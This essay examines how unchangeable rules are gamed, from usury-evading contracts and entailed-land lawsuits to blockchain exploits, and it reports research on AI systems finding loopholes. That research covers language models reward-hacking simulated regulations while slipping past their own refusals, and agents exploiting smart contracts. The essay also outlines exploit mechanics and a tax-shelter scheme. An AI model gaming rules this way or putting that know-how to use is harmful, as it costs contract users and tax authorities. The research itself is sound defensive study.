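Governments could rewrite their tax laws in every year of the profit-shifting data, but some rarer rules can't be rewritten by anyone. Believers attribute bans on interest to God, so no council can amend them. A landowner who ties an estate to his descendants can't change the terms after he dies. More recently, programmers have published contracts on blockchains, which are ledgers kept in sync across many computers, and some of these contracts can never be changed.

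### A loan made of three contracts

Medieval canon law forbade usury, or charging for a loan. According to Joseph Burke's summary of John Noonan's *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury*, a lender could still claim compensation for a loss the loan had caused him or a profit he had missed. He could also put money into a partnership and share the profits. Thomas Aquinas distinguished partnerships from loans by who owned the money. A borrower owns the money he borrows and must repay it whatever happens, so the lender has no claim to what it earns. An investor still owns the money he puts into a partnership, and he loses it if the business fails.

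The triple contract combined a partnership with an insurance policy and a sale. In an example from Decock (2012), *In Defense of Commercial Capitalism*, an investor puts 100 guilders into a merchant's business. The investor pays 5 guilders a year to insure the capital and sells his future profits for 10 guilders a year. The insurer and the buyer can be outsiders, or the merchant can take both roles, in which case he pays the investor a net 5 guilders a year and eventually returns the 100. The table compares this with a loan and with an ordinary partnership that splits profits equally.

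| Merchant's year | Ordinary partnership | Loan at 5% | Triple contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a profit of 30 guilders | Investor gains 15 | Gains 5 | Gains 5 |
| Breaks even | 0 | Gains 5 | Gains 5 |
| Loses 40 guilders of the capital | Investor loses 40 | Gains 5 | Gains 5 |

In the bottom row, the investor under the triple contract loses 40 guilders, gets 40 back from the insurance, pays the premium of 5 and receives 10 for profits that never came.

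The arrangement still differed slightly from a loan. Leonard Lessius, a Jesuit theologian who advised the merchants of Antwerp, held that the investor still owned his money. If the merchant went bankrupt, the investor could therefore reclaim it ahead of the other creditors, as long as it could still be found. Lessius also insisted that the merchant use the money for trade. He could not spend it on his daughter's dowry, for instance, unless he meant to replace it soon.

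Theologians disagreed about how separate the three contracts had to be. Domingo de Soto of Salamanca accepted the arrangement only if the investor bought his insurance from someone other than the merchant. Soto thought a merchant who had to return the money whatever happened was its owner, and therefore a borrower. Cardinal Cajetan let one merchant make all three contracts if he made them one after another. Lessius thought neither condition had anything to do with justice.

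Merchants usually skipped the three contracts and wrote that a customer had "consigned" money to them at a fixed return. Johannes Eck, who defended the triple contract at Bologna in 1515 at a meeting convened by the Fugger banking family, argued that the parties' intention decided what they had agreed. Conrad Summenhart had already pointed out that nobody else in the market can know what two people intend. If Eck was right, a widow could sign a document that looked exactly like a loan at 5%, and whether she had committed usury would depend on what she intended.

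Pope Sixtus V condemned the triple contract in 1586. Lessius and the bishop of Antwerp interpreted his bull leniently, and merchants kept using the contract. The canonist Zypaeus complained in 1635 that they had frustrated more than a century of attempts by church and state to abolish the practice.

### A sale in place of a loan

Islamic law also forbids interest on loans, as most of its jurists understand it, but it lets a seller charge more to a customer who pays later. In a cost-plus sale, or murabaha, the bank buys what the customer wants and resells it to him at a mark-up. Suppose a baker needs a van that costs £10,000. The bank buys it and immediately sells it to him for £11,016, payable in three yearly instalments of £3,672. If he had borrowed £10,000 at 5% a year and made the same three payments, he would have paid interest of £500, £341 and £175, a total of £1,016, which is the same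 as the bank's mark-up.

El-Gamal's *Islamic Finance* makes the same comparison for houses. The mark-up can follow conventional interest rates, and the payment schedule may be identical to a mortgage's. The sale still differs from a loan because the bank briefly owns the van and bears the risk of owning it, and because in principle the agreed price cannot rise if the baker pays late. But competition gives each bank a reason to make its ownership as short and cheap as possible. A baker who needed cash could sell the van immediately for £10,000, which would leave him with cash and a debt to the bank, as a loan would.

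Advocates of Islamic finance had promised to follow the spirit of Islamic jurisprudence, but the industry followed its medieval forms. El-Gamal (2019), in *Limits and Dangers of Shari‘a Arbitrage*, reports that many early practitioners lamented this gap.

### Suing a friend to free the land

English landowners could try to keep an estate in the family by giving it to a man and the heirs of his body. *The Statute of Westminster the Second (De Donis Conditionalibus) 1285* ordered that the donor's will be observed. Land given in this way, called entailed land, passed down the family line and returned to the donor or his heirs if the line died out. The current holder could live off the land but could not sell it in a way that deprived his heir. Landowners often transferred land through a "fine", the agreed settlement of a friendly lawsuit, but the statute prevented holders from using this method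 to evade the rule by providing that a fine would not bar the heir.

Lawyers turned to another friendly lawsuit, the common recovery. Suppose Thomas holds entailed land and wants to sell it to Clement for £1,000.

1. Clement sues Thomas, falsely claiming an older right to the land.
2. Thomas replies that Dickon guaranteed his title, and calls on Dickon to defend it.
3. Dickon accepts that he gave the guarantee, and then fails to defend the case.
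4. The court awards the land to Clement, free of the entail. It orders Dickon to compensate Thomas with other land of equal value, which Thomas's heirs would inherit instead.
5. Dickon, whom the others chose for his poverty, has no land. Clement pays Thomas the £1,000, and the heirs are left with a claim against a man who owns nothing.

The heirs had lost nothing on paper. Lawyers drew the principle from the judges' reasoning in Taltarum's Case of 1472, although the judgment did not state it. The loophole therefore took 187 years after the statute De Donis to become secure, though some landowners may have used it earlier. According to the University of Nottingham's guide to old deeds, a recovery allowed the new owner to sell the land, mortgage it or settle it in a new way. Parliament abolished the procedure in 1833 and let landowners break an entail with a simple deed, but De Donis is still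 on the statute book.

### The judges who went along

Because the enforcers cooperated, these cases are not clean tests of a fixed rule. The judges knew that Dickon owned nothing, and they could have refused to free the land until he produced some. The theologians could all have done as Soto did and called consigned money a loan. The ban on usury also softened later without any new device. Burke dates a change in the practice of confessors to between 1822 and 1836. By then the enforcers themselves had relaxed the ban, and no one can say exactly how much of the earlier erosion had the same cause.

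One way to separate the two is to imagine a machine in the judge's place. It applies the words "nobody who receives money and must return it in full may pay anything extra", and adds up all the contracts between the same two people. It would refuse consigned money at 5% and a triple contract with a single merchant, but it would allow the version with an outside insurer. In that version, the merchant does not have to return capital he has lost, and the insurer who has to cover the loss never received the capital. Soto used the same reasoning. The machine would also allow the baker's van, because he received a van rather than money.

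It would probably allow the common recovery too, since De Donis rules out fines and does not mention recoveries. This case is less certain because the statute also requires that the donor's wishes be followed. A programmer would have to decide whether that sentence was part of the test or only an explanation of it.

So a judge who read the rules literally and never drifted would still have let people earn a safe return and sell entailed land. Investors would have had to find a willing insurer, which costs more than writing "consigned" on a receipt. Drift seems to have made these devices cheaper and therefore more common, but most did not depend on it.

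A machine that enforced rules according to their purpose would first need to identify that purpose. If interest bans exist to stop people profiting without risk, the machine should reject every version of the triple contract, including the one Soto accepted, and treat a bank's ownership of a van for a few seconds as suspect. If the bans exist to protect the poor from moneylenders, it could allow nearly all lending to merchants. The purpose of the entail is easier to identify because the donor's wishes were plain. If a machine had enforced those wishes, the land might still be tied to the same families today.

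### The DAO

A smart contract is a program that holds money on a blockchain and pays it out according to its code. Every computer on the network runs the code identically, and there is no judge to go along with a trick. Nobody can change the code unless its programmers built in a way to do so.

The DAO was an investment fund launched on the Ethereum blockchain in spring 2016. Its members paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on how to invest it. Under the published terms, the code took priority over any description of it. Members who disliked the fund's decisions could split off and take their share with them, but the code that paid them had a flaw.

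1. The attacker's own program asks to withdraw 10 ether.
2. The DAO's code looks up the balance, finds 10 and sends 10.
3. The arrival of the money triggers the attacker's program, which asks for another 10 before The DAO's code has reduced the recorded balance.
4. The record still shows 10, so the code sends 10 more.

After thirty rounds the attacker has 300 ether. The code had two instructions in the wrong order, and each payment followed it exactly.

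Programmers already knew about this type of bug. On 12 June a founder of Slock.it, the company behind the code, announced that no funds were at risk. The next day, according to Junion's *The DAO hack* (2021), a computer science professor at Cornell was examining the code. On 17 June an attacker used the bug to take about $50 million. According to David Gerard's *The DAO*, nobody could stop the attack because changing the code required two weeks of consensus among the participants.

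The same rigidity delayed the attacker, because the code locked the ether in an offshoot of The DAO for several weeks. Friendly hackers used the same bug to move most of the remaining ether to safety while the community argued about what to do.

On 20 July Ethereum's developers carried out a hard fork, a change to the network's software that splits the ledger in two unless everyone adopts it. In *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, called it an "irregular state change". At block 1,920,000 the new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the rescuers' funds into a contract that repaid the members. Roughly 85% of miners, who run the computers that add new blocks to the ledger, were working on the new version.

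The developers edited the ledger that The DAO ran on and left its code unchanged. The code could not be amended from within, but that protected it only while most of the network agreed not to edit the ledger. Paul Dylan-Ennis, a Dublin lecturer quoted in The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, similarly argues that with a strong enough consensus, the "social layer" of a blockchain can overturn the technical one.

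Some people rejected the change. Fortune (2016) reported that they complained of conflicts of interest and said the fork betrayed the principle that "code is law", meaning that whatever the code does is final. They continued the original ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

Ethereum Classic has survived, but lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025) record three "51% attacks" on it in 2020. In such an attack, someone who controls more than half of the mining power rewrites recent payments. The people who stayed with Ethereum Classic wanted a ledger that nobody could rewrite, but most miners had left with the fork, which made attacks cheaper because renting that much power costs less on a small network.

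### Old flaws and simple contracts

Other flaws stay hidden for years. Balancer is a set of contracts in which people pool tokens for others to trade. On 3 November 2025 attackers took more than $100 million from a type of pool that Balancer had introduced in 2022. The attack lasted just over an hour, according to Rekt's *Balancer*.

Two security firms, Trail of Bits and OpenZeppelin, had reviewed Balancer's code. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) discusses the firm's 2021 audits. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), at OpenZeppelin, note that the flaw entered the code after the versions their company had reviewed. OpenZeppelin's review therefore could not protect people who put their money into the later version.

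The error was in the rounding. To compare different tokens, the code multiplied each balance by a rate and always rounded the result down. This removes less than one unit, which is negligible when a balance is in the millions. But if the balance is 9 units and the rate is 1.1, the code turns 9.9 into 9 and loses about 9%. A comment in the code described the effect as "expected to be minimal", which was true of any normal pool. The attackers first traded until a pool held only a few units of a token, then made many small trades while the rounding error was large. This made the pool undervalue its own shares, so the attackers could buy them for less than they were worth.

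The attackers had made a rare case common, as tax planners do in Weisbach's account. But a tax rule usually loses its effect gradually, one taxpayer at a time. Balancer's pools worked for years and then lost a fortune in an hour, because a single user could exploit the flaw as often as he liked. For a contract like this, H, the share of the rule's effect that has been lost, can stay near zero and then jump suddenly. A long record without trouble is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such a contract than for a tax rule.

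People again overrode the code. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, of which about $45 million had reportedly been recovered. Part of that came from Berachain, one of the affected blockchains, which used a hard fork to recover $12.8 million, according to AMBCrypto.

Some simple contracts have done better. Since December 2017, a contract called Wrapped Ether has accepted ether, issued one token for each unit, and paid the ether back to anyone who returned the tokens. It has no owner who could change it. Huge sums have passed through it, so anyone who found a way to empty it would have become very rich. People who send their tokens to the contract's own address by mistake lose them for good, because no line of the code returns them, but this flaw doesn't help anyone steal from other users.

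Wrapped Ether consists of a few dozen lines of code, which a programmer can check in an afternoon. Its wording is also unusually close to its purpose, which is to keep one ether for every token, and the code can count both. Balancer's contracts had to calculate fair prices, and The DAO was supposed to make good investments, which no code could check. Contracts that survived are a biased sample, and most rules that governments care about are more like The DAO than Wrapped Ether.

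### Is everything the code allows allowed?

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading platform run by smart contracts. Mango let users borrow against the value of their positions, and it valued its own token, MNGO, at the price on outside exchanges. Eisenberg built up a very large position in MNGO, then bought the token on those exchanges until its price soared. He borrowed against the inflated value of his position and withdrew the money. He said publicly that he had used the platform as its designers had built it.

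A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, as TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports. The wire fraud charge required a materially false statement. Prosecutors pointed out that Eisenberg had used a function called "borrow" without meaning to repay, but the judge replied that the function could equally have been labeled "Access Collateral". Mango had no rule or promise that would have made using the function without intending to repay a false statement.

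The outcome gives only limited support to the view that "code is law". The commodities convictions were overturned because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the links to New York were a contractor's staff in Manhattan, who had helped to detect the trading, and an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw tokens. Neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes. According to TRM Labs, the judge did find enough evidence of a "manipulative device".

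According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a platform's code can define what its users may expect from one another, but the code was irrelevant to what Eisenberg did on other exchanges, which the court judged by its effect on the wider market. Prosecutors have appealed, arguing that the judge ignored critical evidence (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

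On Mango, Eisenberg gamed the rule by changing the price that the code tested. The purchases that moved the price may still have broken a different law, under which human judges can consider what he was trying to do. Someone who games an automatically enforced rule is therefore safe only if no other rule covers the same conduct.

### When erosion is a relief

A high H is a problem only if the rule's effect was worth having. Lessius thought that enforcing the ban on safe commercial loans would harm the public, because widows and orphans needed an income from their savings but could not run a business, and merchants wanted capital. By his estimate, an industrious merchant could easily earn 10% or 12%. On 1,000 guilders borrowed at 6¼%, he would pay the investor 62.5 guilders and keep between 37.5 and 57.5. The nineteenth-century historian Wilhelm Endemann, whose work Decock discusses, said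 that the ban had led lawyers and theologians to invent new ways of investing.

The common recovery similarly freed owners of entailed land from limits on mortgaging and selling it. Under those limits, an owner might be unable to pay for draining his fields because he could not mortgage them, and a bad farmer could not sell to a better one. The donor who imposed the limits could not have known what his great-grandchildren would need.

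An essay in Church Life Journal criticizes the triple contract as part of an onslaught on the usury ban. It argues that partners share an interest in success, while an unscrupulous lender can profit from a borrower's ruin as interest and fees pile up. On this view, a merchant who replaced a partner with an investor on a guaranteed return lost someone who shared his interest in success, even if he signed gladly. The argument is stronger for poor households than for the merchants of Antwerp, who often preferred a fixed payment because it let them keep their accounts private.

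One useful test of a device that defeats a rule is whether the people the rule protects agree to it. The usury ban protected borrowers, and borrowing merchants welcomed the triple contract. De Donis protected heirs, who had no say when their father sold the land. The DAO's members did not agree to the theft. Consent is only a rough test, though. El-Gamal describes the customers of Islamic banks as a captive market, and a devout baker who pays extra for the bank's paperwork may have no alternative.

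People who look for loopholes have no particular reason to target bad rules rather than good ones. If the lake recovered enough to sustain a catch of 1,000 tonnes, the wide boat would help the town by letting it get around a limit it could not repeal. But the boatbuilder would sell the same boat if the fish were dying out. Even when gaming a rule helps, it is an expensive substitute for repeal. After Taltarum's Case, English landowners paid for sham lawsuits for about 360 years until Parliament let them use a deed instead.

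## Loophole search by AI systems

English lawyers took 187 years to make the common recovery a safe way around De Donis. A computer can try tens of thousands of plans against a rule if someone specifies the rule, the moves people can make and what counts as success. Researchers have run such searches on tax law, simulated regulations and blockchain contracts, with very uneven results.

### The same business at a different tax

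Fratrič and colleagues treat company law rather like a board game. The position is a list of facts, such as which company owns a technology and where the directors manage that company, and a move changes those facts. For example, a corporate group can create a subsidiary, license the technology to it or transfer the ownership. Each country's law determines which moves are allowed and how they are taxed. The program records every legal provision that a plan relies on.

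In one small model, an American group can earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. The model also includes Bermuda, but only as a tax haven. The program starts from a single American company and samples moves, favouring short plans at first and later plans that leave more profit after tax.

Fratrič and colleagues then compare only the plans that earn revenue in all four countries. Since these plans do the same business, they should leave roughly the same profit after tax. Instead, ranking them by profit showed sharp jumps that separated them into groups. Plans in the top group used each of two Dutch tax provisions 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups, which suggested the Dutch Sandwich. The counts did not clearly reveal the Double Irish. A second program, which looked for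 features shared by the most profitable plans, found an Irish company managed from Bermuda that licensed technology to a Dutch one.

This method is attractive because people only have to decide which plans are economically equivalent, without defining a loophole beforehand. But the researchers chose the countries and laws after the scheme had become famous, so they tested whether a search can pick out a known loophole, which is easier than finding an unknown one. Extending the model means translating far more law into code, and even the larger language models they tried were too unreliable at this.

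### Training a model to score well

Another approach is to let a language model read the rule in plain English. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two come from real regulations that authorities later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments and checked whether a model would find the loopholes again. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds such as a magical academy.

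In one of the real settings, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on an air fare and 50 points for arriving. Airlines often charge less for a trip that connects through a hub than for a direct flight to that hub. A traveller who wants to reach the hub can therefore buy the connecting ticket and skip the second flight, a practice known as hidden-city ticketing.

1. The model reads the rule and the scoring system, and writes six plans.
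2. A second language model decides which actions each plan involves, works out the consequences from a prepared description of the setting, and awards a score.
3. Training makes the first model more likely to write plans like the better ones.
4. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the second model writes a patch, a new prohibition that closes it, and adds the patch to the rule.

After ten rounds the model has written 60 plans. Its instructions tell it to pursue a high score and do not ask for loopholes. Recall is the share of the real amendments for which at least one plan used the gap that the amendment later closed. Precision is the share of plans that match some real amendment. Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three searches that had the same budget but no training:

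| Search | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Training over ten rounds | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Writing all 60 plans at once, without patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Asking again after each patch | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Training helped, but a model without it reached most of the same recall by writing 60 plans. In the invented worlds, writing 60 plans at once did better than training, with 61% recall against 52%. The model may have read about the real loopholes, which had appeared in news reports and policy documents. It could not have read about the invented magical academy, although the planted loopholes follow ten well-known types, such as splitting one case into two to raise a count.

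Broad plans may also inflate the scores. One airline plan combined hidden-city ticketing with taking only hand luggage, comparing fuel surcharges and not using a frequent-flyer account, and it matched nine of the ten real amendments. A language model also judged such matches. It agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may give broad plans too much credit.

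When the researchers multiplied the penalties by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. Four other models, some small enough to run on a good home computer, recovered between 46% and 52% of the amendments. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models.

The models' own safeguards did not help much either. The model often refused when asked outright to find a loophole, but almost never when asked to pursue a high score. When the researchers asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

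### What the patches change

In SocioHack, every successful loophole leads to a patch, so the model has to keep looking for new ones. SocioHack therefore does not test a fixed rule, under which the traveller could keep buying hidden-city tickets indefinitely. The second row of the table comes closest to a fixed rule, because the model wrote all its plans against the original wording. That row shows that one batch of plans can uncover about half of the historical loopholes, but not what would happen over many more batches.

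Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five of the real settings. The model kept finding loopholes, ending with 64 for drug patents and 12 for the salary cap in American basketball. In four of the five settings, however, the best score came within the first 40 rounds. Many of the later plans reused the same trick in language that sounded more compliant with the patches. Similarly, if the lake town's council had responded to the wide boat by banning hulls more than five metres wide, a builder could have made the next hull deeper.

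The later loopholes came from the original rules, badly drafted patches or rewording, not from new technology, because the simulated world did not change during those 100 rounds. A run without patches would separate these sources and show how much a model gains by searching an unchanged rule for longer.

For drug patents, the first patch the system found matched a reform that Congress enacted in 2003, and the next ones matched a restriction that the Supreme Court established in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. People had discussed all these reforms in print, so the system could have produced this order from memory as easily as through foresight. Liu and colleagues call the order a tendency rather than a guarantee.

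In every setting, a language model also calculates the consequences from a written description. Human annotators accepted 90% of its judgements about which actions a plan involved, so the scores are not arbitrary. But no real airline lost revenue, and the simulation leaves out problems a traveller could face, such as missing a connection or having to check a suitcase. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence that the mechanism exists and do not claim to measure economic damage.

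### Tax schemes that may not work

Finding loopholes in real tax law is harder, because a scheme that looks clever may fail in court. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) presents Shelter Check, a set of 36 known American tax schemes with the legal texts they rely on. Each scheme took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify, because public descriptions leave out details that a taxpayer would need.

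For every scheme, the researchers wrote a version with one step changed to ensure it would fail. In one scheme, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20, and a chain of trusts gives an American taxpayer the $80 loss. The altered version gives the foreigner final power over the trust, so the American has no loss to deduct.

The researchers then asked four models whether the altered schemes were at least viable, meaning that a taxpayer would have a reasonable legal basis for trying them. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14, Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20, and Llama 3.3, an older open model, accepted 31. The first three models rejected all 36 when asked whether the schemes were correct, but the researchers had rewritten the altered steps until those models rejected them.

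This weakness matters to anyone who wants to use the models in bulk. Suppose a tax office generates 1,000 schemes, of which 20 would work. If a model accepts those 20 and a third of the rest, human experts must check 347 schemes, which takes more than 3,000 hours at nine hours each. A taxpayer with a good lawyer needs only one working scheme, but they must also distinguish it from the others.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also had two 2024 models write whole schemes from only the law, the background and the goal. An expert gave the top grade to 11 of 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview and to seven from Claude 3.5. One of the 11, which seems to be new, uses a common trust fund, where several people pool their money, and a straddle, a pair of contracts in which one side gains whatever the other loses.

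Suppose a taxpayer owns 80% of the fund, which holds a straddle with a $1 million loss on one side and a $1 million gain on the other.

1. The fund sells the losing side, and the taxpayer receives 80% of the loss, or $800,000.
2. The other participants pay in enough money to reduce his share to 20%.
3. Later in the same tax year the fund sells the winning side, and he receives 20% of the gain, or $200,000.

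One participant can deduct a net $600,000 although the fund has broken even. Selling both sides in the same year avoids the limits that Congress placed on straddles. The other participants take most of the taxable gain, so presumably they would have to be people who pay little tax on it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and official documents for the strategy and did not find it, but tax advisers keep their plans private, and no court has ruled on this one.

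Models did much worse at finding flaws in whole statutes. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) asked lawyers to make small, plausible changes that would stop existing laws from working properly. One lawyer narrowed a few definitions so that the law no longer prohibited conduct everyone would expect to be illegal. The models received the original and altered versions of each law and had to explain the damage.

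The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 13.5 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the test barely distinguishes the best model from one that never succeeds. Each puzzle also had only one accepted answer, whereas a real legal system may contain many flaws. The models date from mid-2025, and such a low score is weak evidence of what their successors can do.

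### Contracts that settle the question at once

An AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, can copy a blockchain contract to a private simulation, try an attack and see whether its own balance goes up. Tax schemes are harder to judge because whether they work can depend on a court's opinion.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, ten AI models together produced working attacks on 207 of them. To exclude attacks that might have been in the models' training data, the researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after that data ended. Three models together broke 19 of these, or about 56%, up from 2% a year earlier.

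More recent results vary widely. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts in an updated test, taking a simulated $35 million. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng and Wu, 2026) found no complete success in 110 pairings of an agent with a real incident, even though agents detected up to 65% of the flaws. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent tested exploited 43.7% of the cases. These studies used different models and procedures, and Peng and Wu found that the software around a model also affects its score. The figures therefore do not form a trend, but they do show that AI systems can carry out such attacks.

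All of these tests use contracts that somebody has already exploited. Xiao and colleagues also ran two agents on 2,849 recent contracts without known flaws. Both agents found new flaws in two of them, fewer than one in a thousand. The simulated takings were $3,694, and one of the agents cost $3,476 to run, about $1.22 a contract, which left a profit of $218. At half the cost, the profit would have been nearly $2,000. A search that loses money on small contracts can also be profitable on large ones. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker exploited it.

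A fixed, automatically enforced rule is more like these contracts than like tax law. If people know the wording and the enforcer never deviates from it, they can build a copy of the enforcer and test their plans privately. The boatbuilder, for example, can measure a hull in his shed before he spends money on a launch. Shelter Check probably understates what an AI system could do against such a rule, because its models had to predict how a human court would decide.

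For most rules, finding a loophole that works in a test is only the first step in exploiting it. An agent that finds a flaw on a blockchain can take the money within minutes, but a wide boat requires timber and a crew willing to sail it, and a multinational needs real companies with directors. AI makes loopholes easier to find but doesn't remove these other requirements, so it will most affect rules where finding the loophole was the hardest part.

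### A planner and an auditor

Tax authorities can also search for loopholes. In 2015 and 2016, Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modelled the contest between tax avoiders and auditors with two populations of computer programs, one representing tax schemes and the other audit policies. The populations adapted to each other, a process called coevolution. Schemes that saved tax without attracting an audit survived, as did audit policies that caught tax-saving schemes.

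Bhattacharya (2025) used language models as both tax planner and auditor in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, an MIT thesis supervised by Hemberg and O'Reilly. The planner wrote transactions that would reduce both tax and suspicion, and the auditor wrote patterns to detect them. They worked on a known American scheme called Installment Bogus Optional Basis (iBOB). The planner consistently rediscovered the scheme and found more effective variants. The auditor's patterns became more targeted, and the advantage shifted back and forth between the two.

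When a rule is fixed, only the planners can adapt. Suppose scheme A costs the state £10 million a year and scheme B costs £8 million, and the auditor can watch for only one at a time. Every January the planners move to whichever scheme the auditor is not watching for, and every July the auditor switches to that scheme and stops the loss until the next January. The state loses £5 million and £4 million in alternate years, an average of £4.5 million. If the auditor could only ever watch for A, the planners would use B every year and the state would lose £8 million annually.

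Freezing the auditor stops the swings and leaves the loss higher but steady. The loss would keep growing only if the planners found a scheme C that saved them more than B. Bhattacharya's planner did find better variants, but its auditor kept blocking the old ones, much as SocioHack's patches did. Without that pressure, the planner might have stopped at the first good scheme, or it might have kept improving its plans. Researchers could test this by letting both sides evolve, freezing the auditor halfway and measuring the tax lost from then on.

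### Searching before the wording is final

Rule makers can run the same search before they finalize a rule. Liu and colleagues suggest this for legislation because their model recovered more than half of the amendments, which had often come only after people exploited the gaps. Sadler and Sherburn had their models play reviewers in Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, looking for critical flaws before a law took effect. Xiao and colleagues built their test for programmers to run on a contract before publishing it.

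A loophole search before a fixed rule takes effect is the last chance to correct it. The search costs about a dollar per contract, so there is little excuse for skipping it. Searching legislation would cost more, because experts have to check the loopholes that models propose, but this is a one-time expense and the rule may last for centuries.

AI systems that can find a gap cannot always repair it, however. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm created EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts. The best agent exploited 72% of the flaws and repaired 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the best repair score was 23.4%. Unlike an attack, a repair has to keep the rest of the contract working. Drafters would therefore have to search again after every correction, because the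 new wording may be no better than the old.

The people governed by a rule can also search for loopholes after it is frozen, with better tools than its drafters had. The one-year rise from 2% to 56% on blockchain contracts means that a rule could pass every test available when its drafters froze it and fail a cheap one soon afterwards. Drafters could wait until several generations of models had found nothing new, but later models could still find a loophole.

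An early search also cannot find loopholes that do not exist yet. In the earlier model of accumulating loopholes, removing six of the ten original loopholes cuts the number known after 50 years only from 30 to 24, because most of the 30 arise later. An early search helps more with a rule whose subject matter hardly changes, because most of its loopholes exist from the start.

Tax authorities can use AI to learn how people are getting around a rule even after it can no longer be changed. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 schemes with researchers at the American tax authority and published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to avoid tax. The authority can ask for an amendment to an ordinary law before a scheme spreads, but if the rule is fixed, it can only seek changes to related laws, and a public warning would tell more people about a loophole that nobody can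 close.

Drafters can also test a rule only against the actions they include in the simulation. The program of Fratrič and colleagues could make only three kinds of move, and SocioHack's simulator could score only the actions on its list. If the lake town's council had simulated boats of different lengths but the same width, even a million trials would not have revealed that wider boats could get around the eight-metre limit. A language model trained on texts about boatbuilding might have suggested a wider hull, but the council would still have needed to simulate width to learn how many fish such a boat could carry.

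## Fixed rules built to withstand gaming

If a rule can't change, people have unlimited time to look for loopholes and can keep using the ones they find. But governments that can change their rules are sometimes tempted to do so for bad reasons, and people plan for that too.

### The case for commitment

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, makes the best-known argument for binding a government to fixed rules. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never build levees there. But if it can change its mind, people expect it to protect houses once they are built, so they build them anyway.

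The table puts invented numbers on the example. Higher numbers are better.

| | Council builds no levee | Council builds a levee |
|---|---|---|
| Families build on the hill | Council 10, families 6 | Council 4, families 6 |
| Families build on the plain | Council 0, families 1 | Council 3, families 8 |

Suppose the council decides whether to build a levee after the families have built their houses. If the houses are on the plain, the council prefers to build one, because it gets 3 with a levee and 0 without. The families foresee this and choose the plain, which gives them 8 instead of the 6 they would get on the hill. If the council first bans levees, and no later council can amend the ban, the families can expect only 1 on the plain. They build on the hill, and the council gets 10 instead of 3.

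This is a Stackelberg game, like the headmaster's choice of a cut-off for his school. The council's gain from committing first is called the leader's advantage. Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to patents. Once an invention exists, a government might want to let everybody use it for free, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

Freezing a rule also prevents bad amendments, such as the 1997 change to the Basel accord. It ends lobbying for changes too, though companies would probably lobby harder while legislators were drafting the rule.

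Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, and suggested that new ones take effect only after two years. This delay would stop a government from surprising people, but it might not deter families from settling on a flood plain, because they might be willing to wait two years for a levee.

### What the leader has to know

The council's advantage depends on having the right table. Suppose the drafters forgot that a road on an embankment keeps out water just as well as a levee. The road costs more, so if the families are on the plain and the council builds it, the council gets 2 and the families get 8. The rule bans levees but not roads, so the families build on the plain, knowing the council will prefer 2 to 0.

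Without any rule the council would have got 3, so the ban now leaves it 1 worse off. The ban originally left it 7 better off, so H, the share of the original effect that has been lost, is 114%.

The council must also know what the families want. If they love the river so much that living on the plain is worth 7 to them even with floods, they will build there despite the ban, and the council will get 0.

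*Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* covers the case where designers do not know how people can alter what a rule tests. Its method estimates the possible changes from data on earlier rounds. Designers of a fixed rule have to make this estimate before they freeze the rule, and the same goes for an AI search for loopholes.

### Making honesty the best reply

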